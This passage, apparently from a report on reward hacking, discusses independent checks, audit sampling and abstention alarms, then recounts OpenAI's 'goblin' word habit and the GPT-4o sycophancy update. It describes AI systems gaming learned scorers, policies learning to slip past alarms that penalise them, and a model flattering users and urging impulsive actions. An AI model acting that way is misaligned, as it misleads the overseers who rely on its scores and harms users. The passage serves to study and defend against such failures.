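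Updating also depends on annotators who recognise the exploit. Wang and colleagues warn in their reward-hacking survey that evaluators and policies often adapt towards shared blind spots, a particular risk when an AI judge supplies the new labels. A policy rewarded for an exploit for a while may also keep it, as Wolf and colleagues' continued policies suggest. A developer can reduce that risk by returning the policy to its last sound checkpoint after each correction and repeating the training with the new reward model. The extra compute and labels this requires are a useful measure of the burden of poor robustness.

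### Independent checks and abstention

Monitoring requires a scorer that the optimiser has never used. Wahi reports that in a production system, an automatic prompt edit raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects, measured separately, had not changed.

People can grade only a small sample of responses, so the choice of sample matters. If one response in 1,000 is a serious exploit, a random sample needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of including one. If the exploits all fall in the top 1% by learned score, 29 random responses from that group give the same chance. The developer still needs a random sample of all responses to estimate average quality and to find good responses that score too low.

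An alarm for unfamiliar inputs, such as one triggered by disagreement in an ensemble, lets the system abstain and ask a person. Suppose 1% of responses are badly misjudged, and the alarm catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 responses, people would review 575, of which 80 are badly misjudged, and another 20 badly misjudged responses would go unflagged. Whether the review is worth people's time depends on how much harm one error does.

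The alarm has to stay out of the training reward. If flagged responses receive less reward, the policy learns to write responses that the alarm misses. FAR.AI notes that a check still comes under some optimisation pressure even when people use it only to decide whether to abort a run or change its settings, much as researchers overfit to a test set they consult too often. One remedy is to hold back a final check until the release decision.

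### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of audit and repair that began with a harmless habit. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more.

OpenAI found the first clue by breaking the traffic down by setting. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate about 78 times that of all other responses. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not specify what kind of scorer produced this reward.

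Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the behaviour transferred, and describes a feedback loop in which model outputs containing the words became supervised data for later training. The supervised data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The parallel rise fits this explanation, but retraining without the reward would have been a stronger test.

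OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a crude word filter would have removed good data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions.

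Removing a faulty score therefore does not remove its effects from existing models or from data those models generated. Developers can make repair easier by recording which model and which reward produced each training example, so that they can trace a faulty signal to the data and later models it affected. The words themselves made this fault unusually easy to trace. A reward that favoured slightly overconfident answers would be much harder to trace in an audit.

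### GPT-4o's sycophancy

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update with a more harmful fault. The update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

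Signals that each look useful alone can do harm in combination. Suppose flattery lowers the primary score by 1 and raises the thumbs score by 2. If the thumbs score has a weight of 0.3, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.4, but at a weight of 0.6 it adds 0.2. A closed-loop test therefore has to use the combined reward with its final weights.

OpenAI's offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Neither tested specifically for sycophancy, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good. The problem was clear two days after the rollout finished. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It has since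 committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good.
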